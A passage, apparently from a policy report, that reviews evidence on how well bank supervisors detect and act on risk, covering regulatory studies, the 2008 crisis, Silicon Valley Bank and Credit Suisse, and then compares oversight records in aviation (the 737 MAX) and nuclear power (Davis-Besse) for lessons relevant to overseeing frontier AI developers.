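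Stricter supervision therefore produced more failures, whereas in the thrift study closer supervision seems to have prevented them. The results differ because supervisors in the early 1980s could still keep thrifts out of risky investments, but by late 2008 the bad loans were already on the books, and strict examiners closed banks that lenient ones would have left open. This is another reason not to judge supervisors by the number of failures, which can rise because they are doing their job.

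It's less clear that the strictness saved money. The estimates of speed and cost rest on only 116 failures, and the cost estimate is only weakly significant. Strict examiners probably also closed some banks that were in better shape, which would lower the average cost per failure but increase the number of failures. Correia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether American supervisors close too many banks or too few.

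The lending gap had disappeared by the end of 2018. Part of the gap may have been healthy, because strict examiners discourage banks from renewing loans to borrowers who can't repay. But business lending also fell, even though business loans had defaulted less often than property loans, so some sound borrowers probably got less credit.

Strict supervision can also go with more lending. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2024) studies what happened when the government abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, and stricter agencies took over its banks. According to Correia and colleagues, the paper found that the change led banks to correct weaknesses in their management and lending practices, and that lending increased. The new supervisors arrived in 2011, after the worst of the crisis, which may explain why the result differs from what happened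 under strict supervision in 2008.

Moving bank supervision to a central agency can reduce leniency, but it can also leave the supervisor less well informed. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) examined the European Central Bank's takeover of supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014. The central supervisor treated banks more evenly than national agencies had, but it knew less about them. The closeness that helps an agency know a bank well may also lead it to favour that bank.

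### What examiners know, and when

A supervisor can reduce risk just by being feared, so these results don't show how well examiners understand the banks they visit. The ratings examiners give banks are a more direct test. Correia and colleagues used confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations from 2000 to 2023. Among banks within a year of failure, 70 percent had a rating of 5, the worst, and 7 percent had a 1 or a 2. A forecast based on ratings alone could identify about 75 percent of failures a year ahead while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 percent of other banks.

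The forecast is impressive, but bank failures are so rare that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If 23 of 6,000 banks failed in a year, about the average number for the period, the forecast would catch 17 of them and could also flag up to 60 banks that survive.

The ratings' accuracy is also partly circular, because supervisors usually decide when a bank closes and may already be considering closure when they give it a 5. Ratings predict failure less well over longer horizons, where simple financial ratios did better. In the five years before failure, 52 percent of failing banks' ratings were still 1 or 2. The automatic steps of prompt corrective action often come too late to help. Only about a quarter of failing banks went through them before closing, partly because many did not report critically low capital until just before they closed.

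Beyhaghi and colleagues asked how much examiners add to what outsiders can already see. They took 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023 and predicted each rating from public information. The predictions explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation. They treated the rest as a mixture of private information and the examiner's judgement:

deviation = actual rating − predicted rating.

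Examiners' deviations from the public data were about 12 percent larger when they visited in person than when they worked remotely, and about 15 percent smaller when their office was more than 50 miles from the bank. This fits the idea that examiners pick up soft information on site. But a nearby examiner might also deviate because the bank's managers have won her over, and we can't tell the two apart from the size of a deviation.

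Some of the variation in grades has more to do with the examiner than the bank. An examiner who had been one grade tougher than predicted at other banks tended to be a quarter of a grade tougher at the next one.

Banks respond to these judgements. After a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a company's assets were 5.9 percent lower the next year, and its capital ratio was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. This doesn't prove that the examiner was right, because a bad rating can restrict a bank whether or not it deserves one. Better evidence comes from the companies with unexpectedly lenient ratings, which went on to have slightly more bad loans, so examiners had either misjudged them or encouraged them to take more risk.

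The study's findings only partly fit the theory that examiners are most lenient in booms. Compared with the predictions, ratings were most lenient during the 2008 crisis and strictest in 2014. Pressure from contented borrowers can't easily explain leniency during a crash. Officials may have been avoiding closing banks, or their ratings may have lagged behind the banks' rapidly worsening accounts. The theory better fits the years before the 2023 bank failures, when ratings became lenient again.

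### What the comparisons leave out

Comparing banks can exaggerate how much supervision reduces risk across the whole system. Suppose a closely supervised bank turns away a risky borrower, who then gets the loan from a bank under looser supervision. The first bank has one fewer risky loan and the second has one more, so the study records a difference of two even though the total is unchanged. Liberty Street Economics' *Can I Speak to Your Supervisor?* (2024) reports that some lending moved to other banks after officials issued guidance on commercial property and on loans to heavily indebted companies. It also warns that the studies measured supervision at the levels of the time, and that a dramatic increase might reduce growth much more.

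Federal Reserve economists wrote or co-wrote most of these studies. This is hard to avoid because the ratings and time records are confidential, but it means that few outsiders can check the results, and the agencies have an interest in evidence that their work is useful. The Fed economists have published some findings that are awkward for the agencies, such as that ratings predict poorly at long range. Kandrac and Schlusche also relied mainly on thrifts' financial reports, and Granja and Leuz are university economists, so the case that supervision changes banks' behaviour does not rest entirely on confidential data or on the agencies' own research.

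Supervision's effect on rare disasters is harder to measure. If closer supervision halved the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, researchers who followed 200 closely supervised banks and 200 others for ten years would expect one catastrophe in the first group and two in the second, a difference that could easily be luck. Researchers therefore measure bad loans and unsteady earnings, hoping that whatever reduces these also makes disasters less likely, though it may not. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors spread good risk management from bank to bank. This would make each bank safer in ordinary times, but banks that all manage risk the same way can also fail because of the same mistake.

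The samples also leave out the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The study by Hirtle and colleagues omits the very largest companies because there are no similar companies to compare them with, and the crisis study by Correia and colleagues covers only state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), conference slides on the papers by Correia and colleagues and by Beyhaghi and colleagues, adds that both papers mostly reflect stress that built up slowly, and that the next crisis may be different.

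The thrift study comes closest to testing supervision of an unfamiliar activity, because most thrift managers were new to commercial property lending. But officials already knew which loans to worry about. Until 1980, their rules had required capital of 7 or 8 percent against commercial property and construction loans, compared with 3 percent for family mortgages. None of these studies tests how supervisors handle a danger that nobody had measured before, and officials overseeing frontier AI developers would probably face several such dangers.

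## What inquiries into bank failures found

The studies of natural experiments mostly leave out very large banks and sudden crises, but official inquiries cover both. Investigators can read confidential memos and question examiners, so they can often tell whether supervisors failed to see a risk, misunderstood it or acted too late. Comparing inquiries held years apart also gives some idea of whether the agencies learned from their mistakes.

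### The crisis of 2007–2009

By 2007 American lenders had made millions of mortgages with few checks on whether the borrowers could pay. When house prices fell, the losses spread through securities that banks around the world held, and in late 2008 governments had to rescue many of the largest banks. Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate. The commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable, and that regulators had ample power in many areas but chose not to use it. One of its main examples was the Federal Reserve. A 1994 law let the Federal Reserve ban unfair mortgage practices by any lender, including lenders it did not supervise, but it did not issue broad rules under that law until July 2008.

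The six commissioners chosen by Democrats supported the report, and the four chosen by Republicans dissented. Three of the dissenters pointed out that several European countries had housing bubbles and bank failures under quite different regulators, so lax American regulation could not be the whole explanation. This is a fair objection to blaming regulators for the bubble, but it is less persuasive about individual banks, because examiners could have pressed a bank to hold more capital or fewer mortgage securities regardless of house prices.

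The commission may also have overstated what regulators could do. Many mortgage lenders and securities firms had no federal bank supervisor. Where the Federal Reserve supervised a whole banking group, the law directed it to focus on the safety of the group's banks and to rely heavily on other agencies for the rest.

The Federal Reserve held two reviews of its own and later summarised both. Staff in Washington did one, and the New York Fed commissioned the other from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University. The Washington review found that supervisors had lacked a full picture of large firms' weaknesses, had paid too little attention to unlikely but severe events, and had not always demanded quick repairs when they found faults. Beim's review found that examiners had moved from studying a bank's risks to studying its procedures for managing them. They also tended to judge banks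 against one another, which is little help when all the banks are weakening at the same time.

Beim could question anyone at the New York Fed. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), he described a culture in which managers sought consensus and layers of review watered down examiners' findings. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) adds that some of his interviewees blamed the staff who dealt with the banks for being too junior and unsure of themselves to press for changes. Neither review got beyond a draft, and both circulated mainly inside the Federal Reserve. They still had a large influence on how it supervises the very biggest banks, but much less on its supervision of the next-largest banks.

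Supervisors did better at seeing the danger in commercial property. In January 2006 they proposed guidance with two warning levels. A bank would get closer attention if its construction and land loans exceeded 100 percent of its capital, or if its total commercial property loans exceeded 300 percent. Many members of Congress attacked the proposal. Small banks were especially angry, because property was one of the few kinds of lending where they could still compete with national banks. The agencies issued the guidance in December 2006 but stressed that the levels were not limits on lending.

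The regulators had therefore understood the risk at least two years before the wave of bank failures. They then spent most of a year defending a fairly mild response. It's hard to know how much a faster or tougher response would have achieved, since many of the loans that went bad were already on the banks' books by 2006.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found a similar pattern when it reviewed the failures of 35 state-chartered banks between 2009 and 2011. Many examiners had identified the main risks but did not act soon enough to make the banks reduce them. In many cases they decided to act only when the bank was already too weak to recover.

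### How Silicon Valley Bank became fragile

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, as investors put large sums into start-ups and the start-ups deposited the money at the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* compares the bank's parent group with other large American banking groups, except the very biggest, at the end of 2022.

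| End of 2022 | Silicon Valley Bank's group | Other large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deposits above the insurance limit | 94% | 41% |
| Securities as a share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Share of securities classed as "held to maturity" | 78% | 42% |
| Core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 12% | 10% |

The uninsured deposits in the first row made the bank prone to runs, because federal insurance normally covers only $250,000 per depositor and customers with more than that have good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The second and third rows show where the bank had put their money. It had bought mostly government-backed bonds, which were very unlikely to default but would lose value if interest rates rose. The held-to-maturity bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so their price would fall by roughly 6.2 percent for each percentage point that rates rose. The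 bank had $98 billion of these bonds in 2021, so each point would reduce their value by about $6 billion.

In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.25 percent to 4.5 percent, which lowered the market value of the bank's bonds. Accounting rules let a bank report held-to-maturity bonds at cost, so most of the losses did not reduce its reported capital. This is why the last row of the table looks healthy. Tarullo cites an estimate that the bank's equity at the end of 2022 was $15 billion on paper but minus $3 billion at market prices. The bank could survive only if its depositors stayed and continued to accept low interest.

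The bank's own models gave warnings, and its managers responded by changing the models. One measure, the economic value of equity, estimates the long-term effect of interest rates on a bank:

economic value of equity = present value of assets − present value of liabilities.

Suppose a bank has $100 of bonds with a duration of six years and $90 of deposits that it expects to behave like two-year debt. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose about $6 in value. The value of the bank's deposit liabilities also falls, by about $1.80, because the bank keeps paying depositors the old, lower rates for a while. The bank's equity therefore falls by about $4.20. If the managers instead assume that the deposits will behave like five-year debt, the estimated fall in liabilities becomes $4.50 and the estimated loss of equity shrinks to $1.50, even though the bank holds the same bonds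 and deposits.

Silicon Valley Bank had been breaching its limit on this measure on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it lengthened the assumed life of its deposits, which made the risk look smaller for a while. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes the change as poorly supported, because many of the deposits were new and rising rates usually make depositors leave sooner. Between March and July the bank also removed its hedges against higher rates, because its managers expected rates to fall and wanted to protect short-term profits.

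It did much the same with its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank could keep paying out cash during heavy withdrawals. At the end of August 2022, the bank was about $18 billion short of what it would need to get through 30 days. In October it adopted new assumptions that cut the requirement by about $13 billion. The supervisors knew about the new assumptions and planned to review them the following year.

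### What its supervisors knew and did

The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes risks that supervisors identified before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised the bank together with a California state agency. As early as March 2019, their examiners wrote that its funding was concentrated and could prove volatile at short notice. At the end of 2020, staff in Washington began to flag the danger of rising interest rates.

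The supervisors saw the main risks but did not understand how badly the risks could combine. They seem to have shared the managers' belief that loyal customers would stay. One of their standard measures of stable funding counted the bank's large uninsured accounts as dependable, because it excluded only large fixed-term deposits and deposits bought through brokers. The safety of government-backed bonds also reassured the supervisors, although the bank might have to sell the bonds at a loss to repay depositors.

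Even when they understood a problem, they responded slowly. The table combines the inspector general's account with the Federal Reserve's own review, often called the Barr report after Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision.

| Date | At the bank | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Assets had passed $100 billion | Rated liquidity 1 (strong) and management 2 (satisfactory) |
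| November 2021 | A specialist examination found basic flaws in how it planned for withdrawals | Issued six findings but left the ratings alone |
| April 2022 | It admitted to gaps in its control of interest-rate risk | Recorded no concerns and did not change their plans |
| August 2022 | It was failing its own 30-day liquidity test | Cut the overall rating from 2 to 3, and liquidity from 1 to 2, which was still satisfactory |
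| November 2022 | Interest income was falling, though its model had predicted a rise | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade for early 2023 |
| March 2023 | Depositors ran | Were still drafting a confidential agreement on repairs that they had begun the previous summer |

The supervisors never carried out a full examination of interest-rate risk. They put it off so that they could look at governance and liquidity first, and the bank failed before the new date. (That date was May 2023 according to the inspector general, and the third quarter according to the Barr report.)

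On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors, many of whom knew one another through the same venture capital funds, withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that Silicon Valley Bank's managers expected depositors to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, which would have brought the total to about 85 percent of deposits. California's regulator closed the bank that morning, and by May the expected cost to the deposit insurance fund was about $16 billion.

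Nobody could have repaired the bank in the two days after its announcement. To prevent a run this fast, supervisors have to act months earlier, when the evidence is weaker and the bank can still report good profits.

Regulators closed Signature Bank two days later. It had also grown fast on large uninsured deposits, many of them from cryptocurrency businesses, and the FDIC had been slow to press the bank about the problems examiners found. First Republic, which failed in May, had fewer uninsured deposits and less exposure to interest rates than Silicon Valley Bank. Tarullo thinks it might have survived if the other two failures had not frightened its customers. If he is right, counting all three as failures of supervision somewhat overstates how often supervisors failed, but their mistakes at the first two banks did more damage than those banks' losses suggest.

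### Why they were slow

The inspector general's report puts much of the blame on how the Federal Reserve allocated examiners. The Fed treated banks with between $10 billion and $100 billion in assets as one group and used a computer model to estimate how many examiner hours each bank needed. The 2020 estimate for Silicon Valley Bank was 3,920 hours, with 2,880 of them on loans and only 50 on liquidity. The model's designers had built it for banks with less than $10 billion in assets and tested it on the 2008 crisis, when small banks mostly failed because of bad loans. The San Francisco team spent 6,872 hours on the bank, more than the estimate but less than in earlier years, when the bank was much smaller. About three examiners worked on it full-time.

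The pandemic further weakened supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. In 2020 the Federal Reserve decided that the bank was a low priority because technology companies were suffering less than hotels and restaurants, and it cancelled five examinations.

Once the bank had grown past $100 billion, its supervision moved to a larger team with more experience of complex banks. But this team only began to form around the time of the move and was not fully staffed until August 2022, when the bank had more than doubled in size since passing $100 billion. The new examiners inherited a satisfactory rating from July 2021 and were reluctant to overturn it within a few months. In 2022 they spent 24,719 hours on the bank, more than three times what the old team spent in 2019.

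The two teams made nearly opposite mistakes. The first team saw weak risk management but gave the bank good ratings because its financial results were strong. The second focused on risk management and paid too little attention to the bank's worsening finances.

The inquiries agree less about the effect of politics. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and the Federal Reserve relaxed them further the next year. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says the changes weakened supervision as well as the rules. Examiners told the reviewers that their leaders wanted less burden on banks and more proof before any action, although nobody had made this a formal policy. In 2021 examiners dropped a planned agreement with the bank about its computer systems because they thought senior officials would not pursue it.

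The law firm Davis Polk disputes this account. Its *Silicon Valley Bank failure* points out that the inspector general was harsher on the supervisory staff and did not blame a less assertive culture under Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor. Everyone involved had an interest in the answer, since Barr had opposed much of what Quarles did, examiners had reason to blame their leaders, and Davis Polk advises banks. Quarles had left the job by late 2021, so his policies can't fully explain the delays of 2022, though habits in a large agency may outlast the person who encouraged them.

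The case that weaker rules mattered is firmer, because staff could calculate what the old rules would have required. Under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the required amount of easily sold assets in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. It would have had to avoid or address the shortfall whether or not an examiner had persuaded it of the risk, though nobody can say whether that would have prevented the run.

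The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar view of the delays in a 2023 review. It again proposed that unsafe practices, as well as low capital, should automatically trigger regulatory action. The existing triggers did not take effect at Silicon Valley Bank because its reported capital stayed above the required minimum until it failed.

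### Credit Suisse and the question of powers

Nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank. Credit Suisse's problems had built up over several years. In 2021 it lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an American investment firm, collapsed, and had to freeze about $10 billion of customers' money in funds linked to the lender Greensill. Customers withdrew well over 100 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022.

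FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, almost certainly knew about Credit Suisse's weaknesses. By its own account, it carried out 108 on-site reviews from 2018 to 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. It had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. FINMA later argued that it had reached the limits of its powers. It asked parliament for the power to fine banks, which American and British regulators have, and for a system that holds individual executives responsible for particular parts of the business, which Swiss law lacked.

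A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2024 that Credit Suisse's managers were chiefly responsible for the bank's collapse. It did not find that the authorities had caused the collapse, but it criticised the financial regulator, FINMA, for granting the parent bank generous relief from its capital requirements in 2017. The relief made the parent bank look stronger than it was, and FINMA's decision to grant it was not due to a lack of powers.

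FINMA probably lacked both some powers it needed and the will to use those it had. It could restrict a bank's business, demand more capital and bar individuals from senior posts, and any of these can hurt a bank more than a fine. But it had to justify strong measures in court if the bank appealed, and a public dispute could have started the run it feared. The American case gives some reason to doubt that the power to fine would have changed much. The Federal Reserve could fine banks and issue binding orders, but it still spent months drafting a confidential agreement with Silicon Valley Bank.

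### What recurs, and what hindsight adds

The inquiries into the American failures reached similar conclusions. Banks grew faster than their ability to control risk, while profits made examiners less willing to insist on changes. Examiners usually found at least part of the problem, but then looked for more evidence or waited for colleagues to agree, often until it was too late. Credit Suisse fits this pattern less well because it was shrinking and its losses were public, but there too the supervisor identified far more problems than it got the bank to fix.

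The repetition suggests that the agencies are bad at learning. Beim warned in 2009 about consensus, deference in good times and examiners checking procedures instead of risks, and the Barr report found versions of all three 14 years later. However, the Barr report selected earlier findings that resembled the Silicon Valley Bank case, so findings that the agency had successfully acted on were less likely to be included.

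Hindsight is a more general problem, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges. The *Preface* also says that staff wrote the Barr report in less than seven weeks. On March 1, 2023, nine days before Silicon Valley Bank closed, 12 of the 24 stock analysts who covered it recommended buying its shares and only one recommended selling. The credit rating agencies had not changed their ratings for years. Examiners had better information than these outsiders, but the outsiders' optimism suggests that the failure was less obvious than a timeline of missed warnings makes it look.

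The reports record little of examiners' discussions, so an outsider often can't tell whether an examiner missed a risk or raised it and lost the argument. Tarullo adds that an agency investigating itself may want to protect some offices or blame others.

These objections are stronger against some findings than others. Investigators who say that examiners should have foreseen a run of that speed are probably relying heavily on hindsight. But the six liquidity findings dated from November 2021. According to the Federal Reserve, the San Francisco team also sent senior officials a memo on December 1, 2022, naming liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession and describing the losses it would face if it had to sell its bonds. The need for a prompt response to these warnings was clear without hindsight.

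The inquiries don't show how often such delays do no harm. In June 2022 Federal Reserve staff put Silicon Valley Bank's parent on a watch list of companies at high risk of a downgrade. To judge how serious that warning was, we would need to know how many other companies were on the list and what happened to them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings against it when it failed, compared with about ten each at similar banks, most of which survived.

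Silicon Valley Bank's failure was also unusual. Most banks that are about to fail already have the worst rating, 5, but Silicon Valley Bank had a 3, which by definition meant that failure was unlikely. Most failing banks decline slowly because of bad loans, which supervisors are much better at recognising. The three American failures of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how supervisors usually perform, but may be a better guide to how they handle unfamiliar, fast-moving dangers.

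### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the leaders of the American banking agencies have been reducing supervision, and they cite Silicon Valley Bank as a case in which paperwork distracted examiners from financial risks. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had made this argument to the House Oversight Committee in 2023. He testified that examination had come to resemble management consulting and needed to return to the core risks to a bank's finances.

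The 31 open findings give this argument some support. Thirteen concerned computer systems, data or information security. Six concerned liquidity, but they were about planning, limits, testing and oversight rather than the bank's actual shortage of cash. Only one concerned interest rates, and examiners issued it four months before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve OIG also found that the second team had looked at procedures when it should have been looking at the bank's finances.

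But the first team relied on financial results, and it gave the bank its best ratings. In 2021 the bank had record earnings, good capital ratios and a huge stock of safe bonds. The clearest early sign of trouble was poor risk management, including the bank's repeated breaches of its own limits. The November 2021 findings were about procedure, but in one of them examiners objected to the bank's assumptions about how depositors would behave under stress, which was closely related to the bank's main problem. An examiner who ignored procedure would have had little to object to until rates rose.

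This makes it hard to judge the narrower grounds for intervention. At Silicon Valley Bank, a test of financial harm like the one in the OCC and FDIC's joint rule would have removed many of the 13 technology findings and might have given examiners more time for interest rates. But it would also have given the bank grounds to contest the liquidity findings in 2021, when the bank was still taking in deposits at a record pace. Examiners there already felt they needed too much proof.

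The Federal Reserve has also changed its ratings for large banking groups, which receive separate grades for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Previously, a group with a "deficient" grade on any of the three no longer counted as well managed, which limits its ability to expand. Since late 2025, a group can have one grade at the milder of the two deficient levels and still count as well managed. Supporters of the change say that a group with sound finances should not suffer because of a subjective grade for its management. In August 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent had a mix of grades that the new rule allows, with a mild deficiency in governance and satisfactory grades for capital and liquidity. The subjective governance grade proved more accurate than the other two.

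The agency has also limited horizontal reviews, in which one team examines the same practice at several banks. Banks dislike these reviews because examiners may treat the most cautious bank's methods as a standard for everyone. Yet the examination that exposed the liquidity problems in 2021 used specialists from around the Federal Reserve and methods developed for horizontal reviews. Examiners quickly found basic weaknesses that years of ordinary examinations had missed. A horizontal review was under way when the bank failed, and its provisional finding was that the bank's stress test underestimated how fast depositors would leave. But supervisors had put off action in 2022 partly to wait for that review.

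The Federal Reserve's plan to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent became public in October 2025. The failed bank's history suggests that an agency needs spare experts it can move to a fast-growing bank early, and such people are harder to find after a large cut. The history does not show that more staff would have saved the bank, since it failed even though supervisors' hours more than tripled.

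*Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on dismissing agency heads, may affect supervision less directly. If the ruling extends to the bank agencies, presidents will find it easier to install leaders who share their views on how strict to be. The examiners who dropped the planned agreement with Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 had no order to do so and were guessing what their leaders wanted. Leaders who depend more on the president could send stronger signals, towards strictness under some presidents and leniency under others. But Tarullo notes that the failings at the three American banks continued under leaders appointed by both parties.

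## The record in aviation, nuclear power, medicines and offshore drilling

Bank supervisors usually saw trouble coming and acted too late. Oversight of any complex industry may tend to fail this way, or the pattern may come from something particular to banking, such as deposit insurance. The records of regulators of aircraft, reactors, medicines and oil wells offer a rough check on whether the pattern extends beyond banking. Outsiders also struggle to judge those products, but their failures can kill people, which makes some of the results easier to count.

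### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve both the design of an American airliner, with a type certificate, and each finished plane, with an airworthiness certificate. For both, the agency relies heavily on delegation, which means using a firm's own staff or documents for part of the checking. At Boeing, employees called "authorized representatives" act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries.

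Congress first allowed delegation in the 1920s, and the practice grew as aircraft became more complex. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) reports that delegates outnumbered the FAA's certification staff by about 3 to 1 in 1980 and 11 to 1 in 1992. By 1993, congressional auditors estimated that the agency was delegating 90 to 95 percent of its regulatory activities.

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, thinks the FAA would depend on manufacturers even with unlimited money. One of his examples is the test of whether a jet engine can survive swallowing a bird. Engineers run the engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots, aiming at its most vulnerable point, which depends on the bird's weight and speed and on the design of the blades. Critics wanted the test at 250 knots, the speed limit at low altitude. The FAA replied that 200 knots is harsher because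 each blade cuts off a bigger slice of bird, but the pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this. Settling such a dispute takes long experience with these engines, and most people who have it work for the manufacturers.

The FAA can't fully judge a design, so it judges whether the engineers are competent and honest, then trusts much of what they report. In 1998 the National Research Council advised the agency to concentrate on manufacturers' design teams and processes instead of looking for faults in particular designs. One drawback of this approach is that the FAA knows least about the newest technology. A 1989 review found that its branches for advanced computer systems had delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans, while the branches for aircraft structures had delegated the least.

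Defenders of delegation argue that manufacturers want safe planes as much as the regulator does. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the DC-10, few bought its successor, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete, because a manufacturer whose survival depends on a new model also needs to finish it on time.

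Boeing was in that position with the 737 MAX, which it built to compete with a new Airbus. The plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on flights from Jakarta and Addis Ababa. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

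The table below draws on *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four authorized representatives who knew told the agency |
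| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because a "new function" could mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that the agency heard of it |
| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The representative did not tell the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | Hours later, officials let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and learned of the redesign only after the first crash |

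The simulator result was important because federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. But Boeing had no legal duty to share the result, and the committee accepts that some of the representatives' other omissions broke no rule. The representatives also had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of those who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

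The committee blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees at the public's expense. Its best evidence for capture comes from cases other than MCAS, including one in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing on lightning protection for the 787. Ignorance explains more of what went wrong with the MCAS software. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash, even though the FAA and Boeing had both followed the established process. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

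Downer's argument only partly explains this failure. The FAA may be unable to judge every detail of a jet engine, but if someone had told its engineers that MCAS had become more powerful and that a test pilot had struggled with it, they could easily have understood both facts.

After the first crash, the FAA knew about the problem but was slow to act. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, and by then China, Canada and the European Union had already done so. Senate Commerce Committee staff later found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the plane could return to service.

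Flying has nonetheless become very safe. Worldwide, the risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly halving every decade, according to MIT News' *Study*. IATA (2026), the airlines' association, counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. The trend has exceptions, such as 2025, when 394 people died on board, about twice the recent average.

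The safest period in these figures, 2018–2022, includes both 737 MAX crashes, so a good average can hide a serious failure of certification. It is also hard to say how much credit regulators deserve. Arnold Barnett, who calculated the figures with Jan Reig Torra, mentions better equipment and training as well as the work of agencies such as the FAA, but their study did not separate these effects. The group of countries with the worst records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the best group. Part of that gap may reflect weaker oversight, but poorer countries also have worse airports and less money for maintenance. The worst group's figures also include the 737 MAX deaths, although an American agency had certified the plane.

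In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The crew landed safely, and investigators found that four bolts were missing. The National Transportation Safety Board's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* attributes the accident to Boeing's poor training and oversight of factory workers. The board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, also found that the FAA had contributed by failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with how it removed and replaced parts. Delegation of the final check was not the cause, because the FAA had taken over that check for every 737 MAX in 2019. The FAA cleared this plane itself, but a final check is a poor way to find missing bolts behind a cabin wall.

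The FAA responded by limiting production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). From September 2025, Boeing and the agency certified finished planes in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality whoever did the checking, and let Boeing resume certifying all the planes in July. Alternating weeks allow a fairly good comparison, but Boeing knew that its results would decide whether it got its powers back.

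The agency has been much slower with new designs. The FAA approved the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review (FAA, 2026). The delay lost Boeing sales, but it also made the plane safer, because Boeing had to change the flight-control software and redesign an anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet. Boeing also has to pass an FAA audit before it can deliver planes from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). But the FAA has been slow to act on one of the main lessons of MCAS. In mid-2026 it still had not followed the Department of Transportation OIG's recommendation to update its rule on adding new technology to old designs.

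### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and has kept inspectors at the plants since the late 1970s. Each site normally has at least two resident inspectors, who can walk around the plant and read its records. The agency moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the staff. These inspectors are the nearest equivalent to the teams that supervise the largest banks.

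Resident inspectors did not prevent a near-disaster at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC learned that the nozzles passing through the lids of similar reactors could crack and leak. It asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a planned shutdown the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

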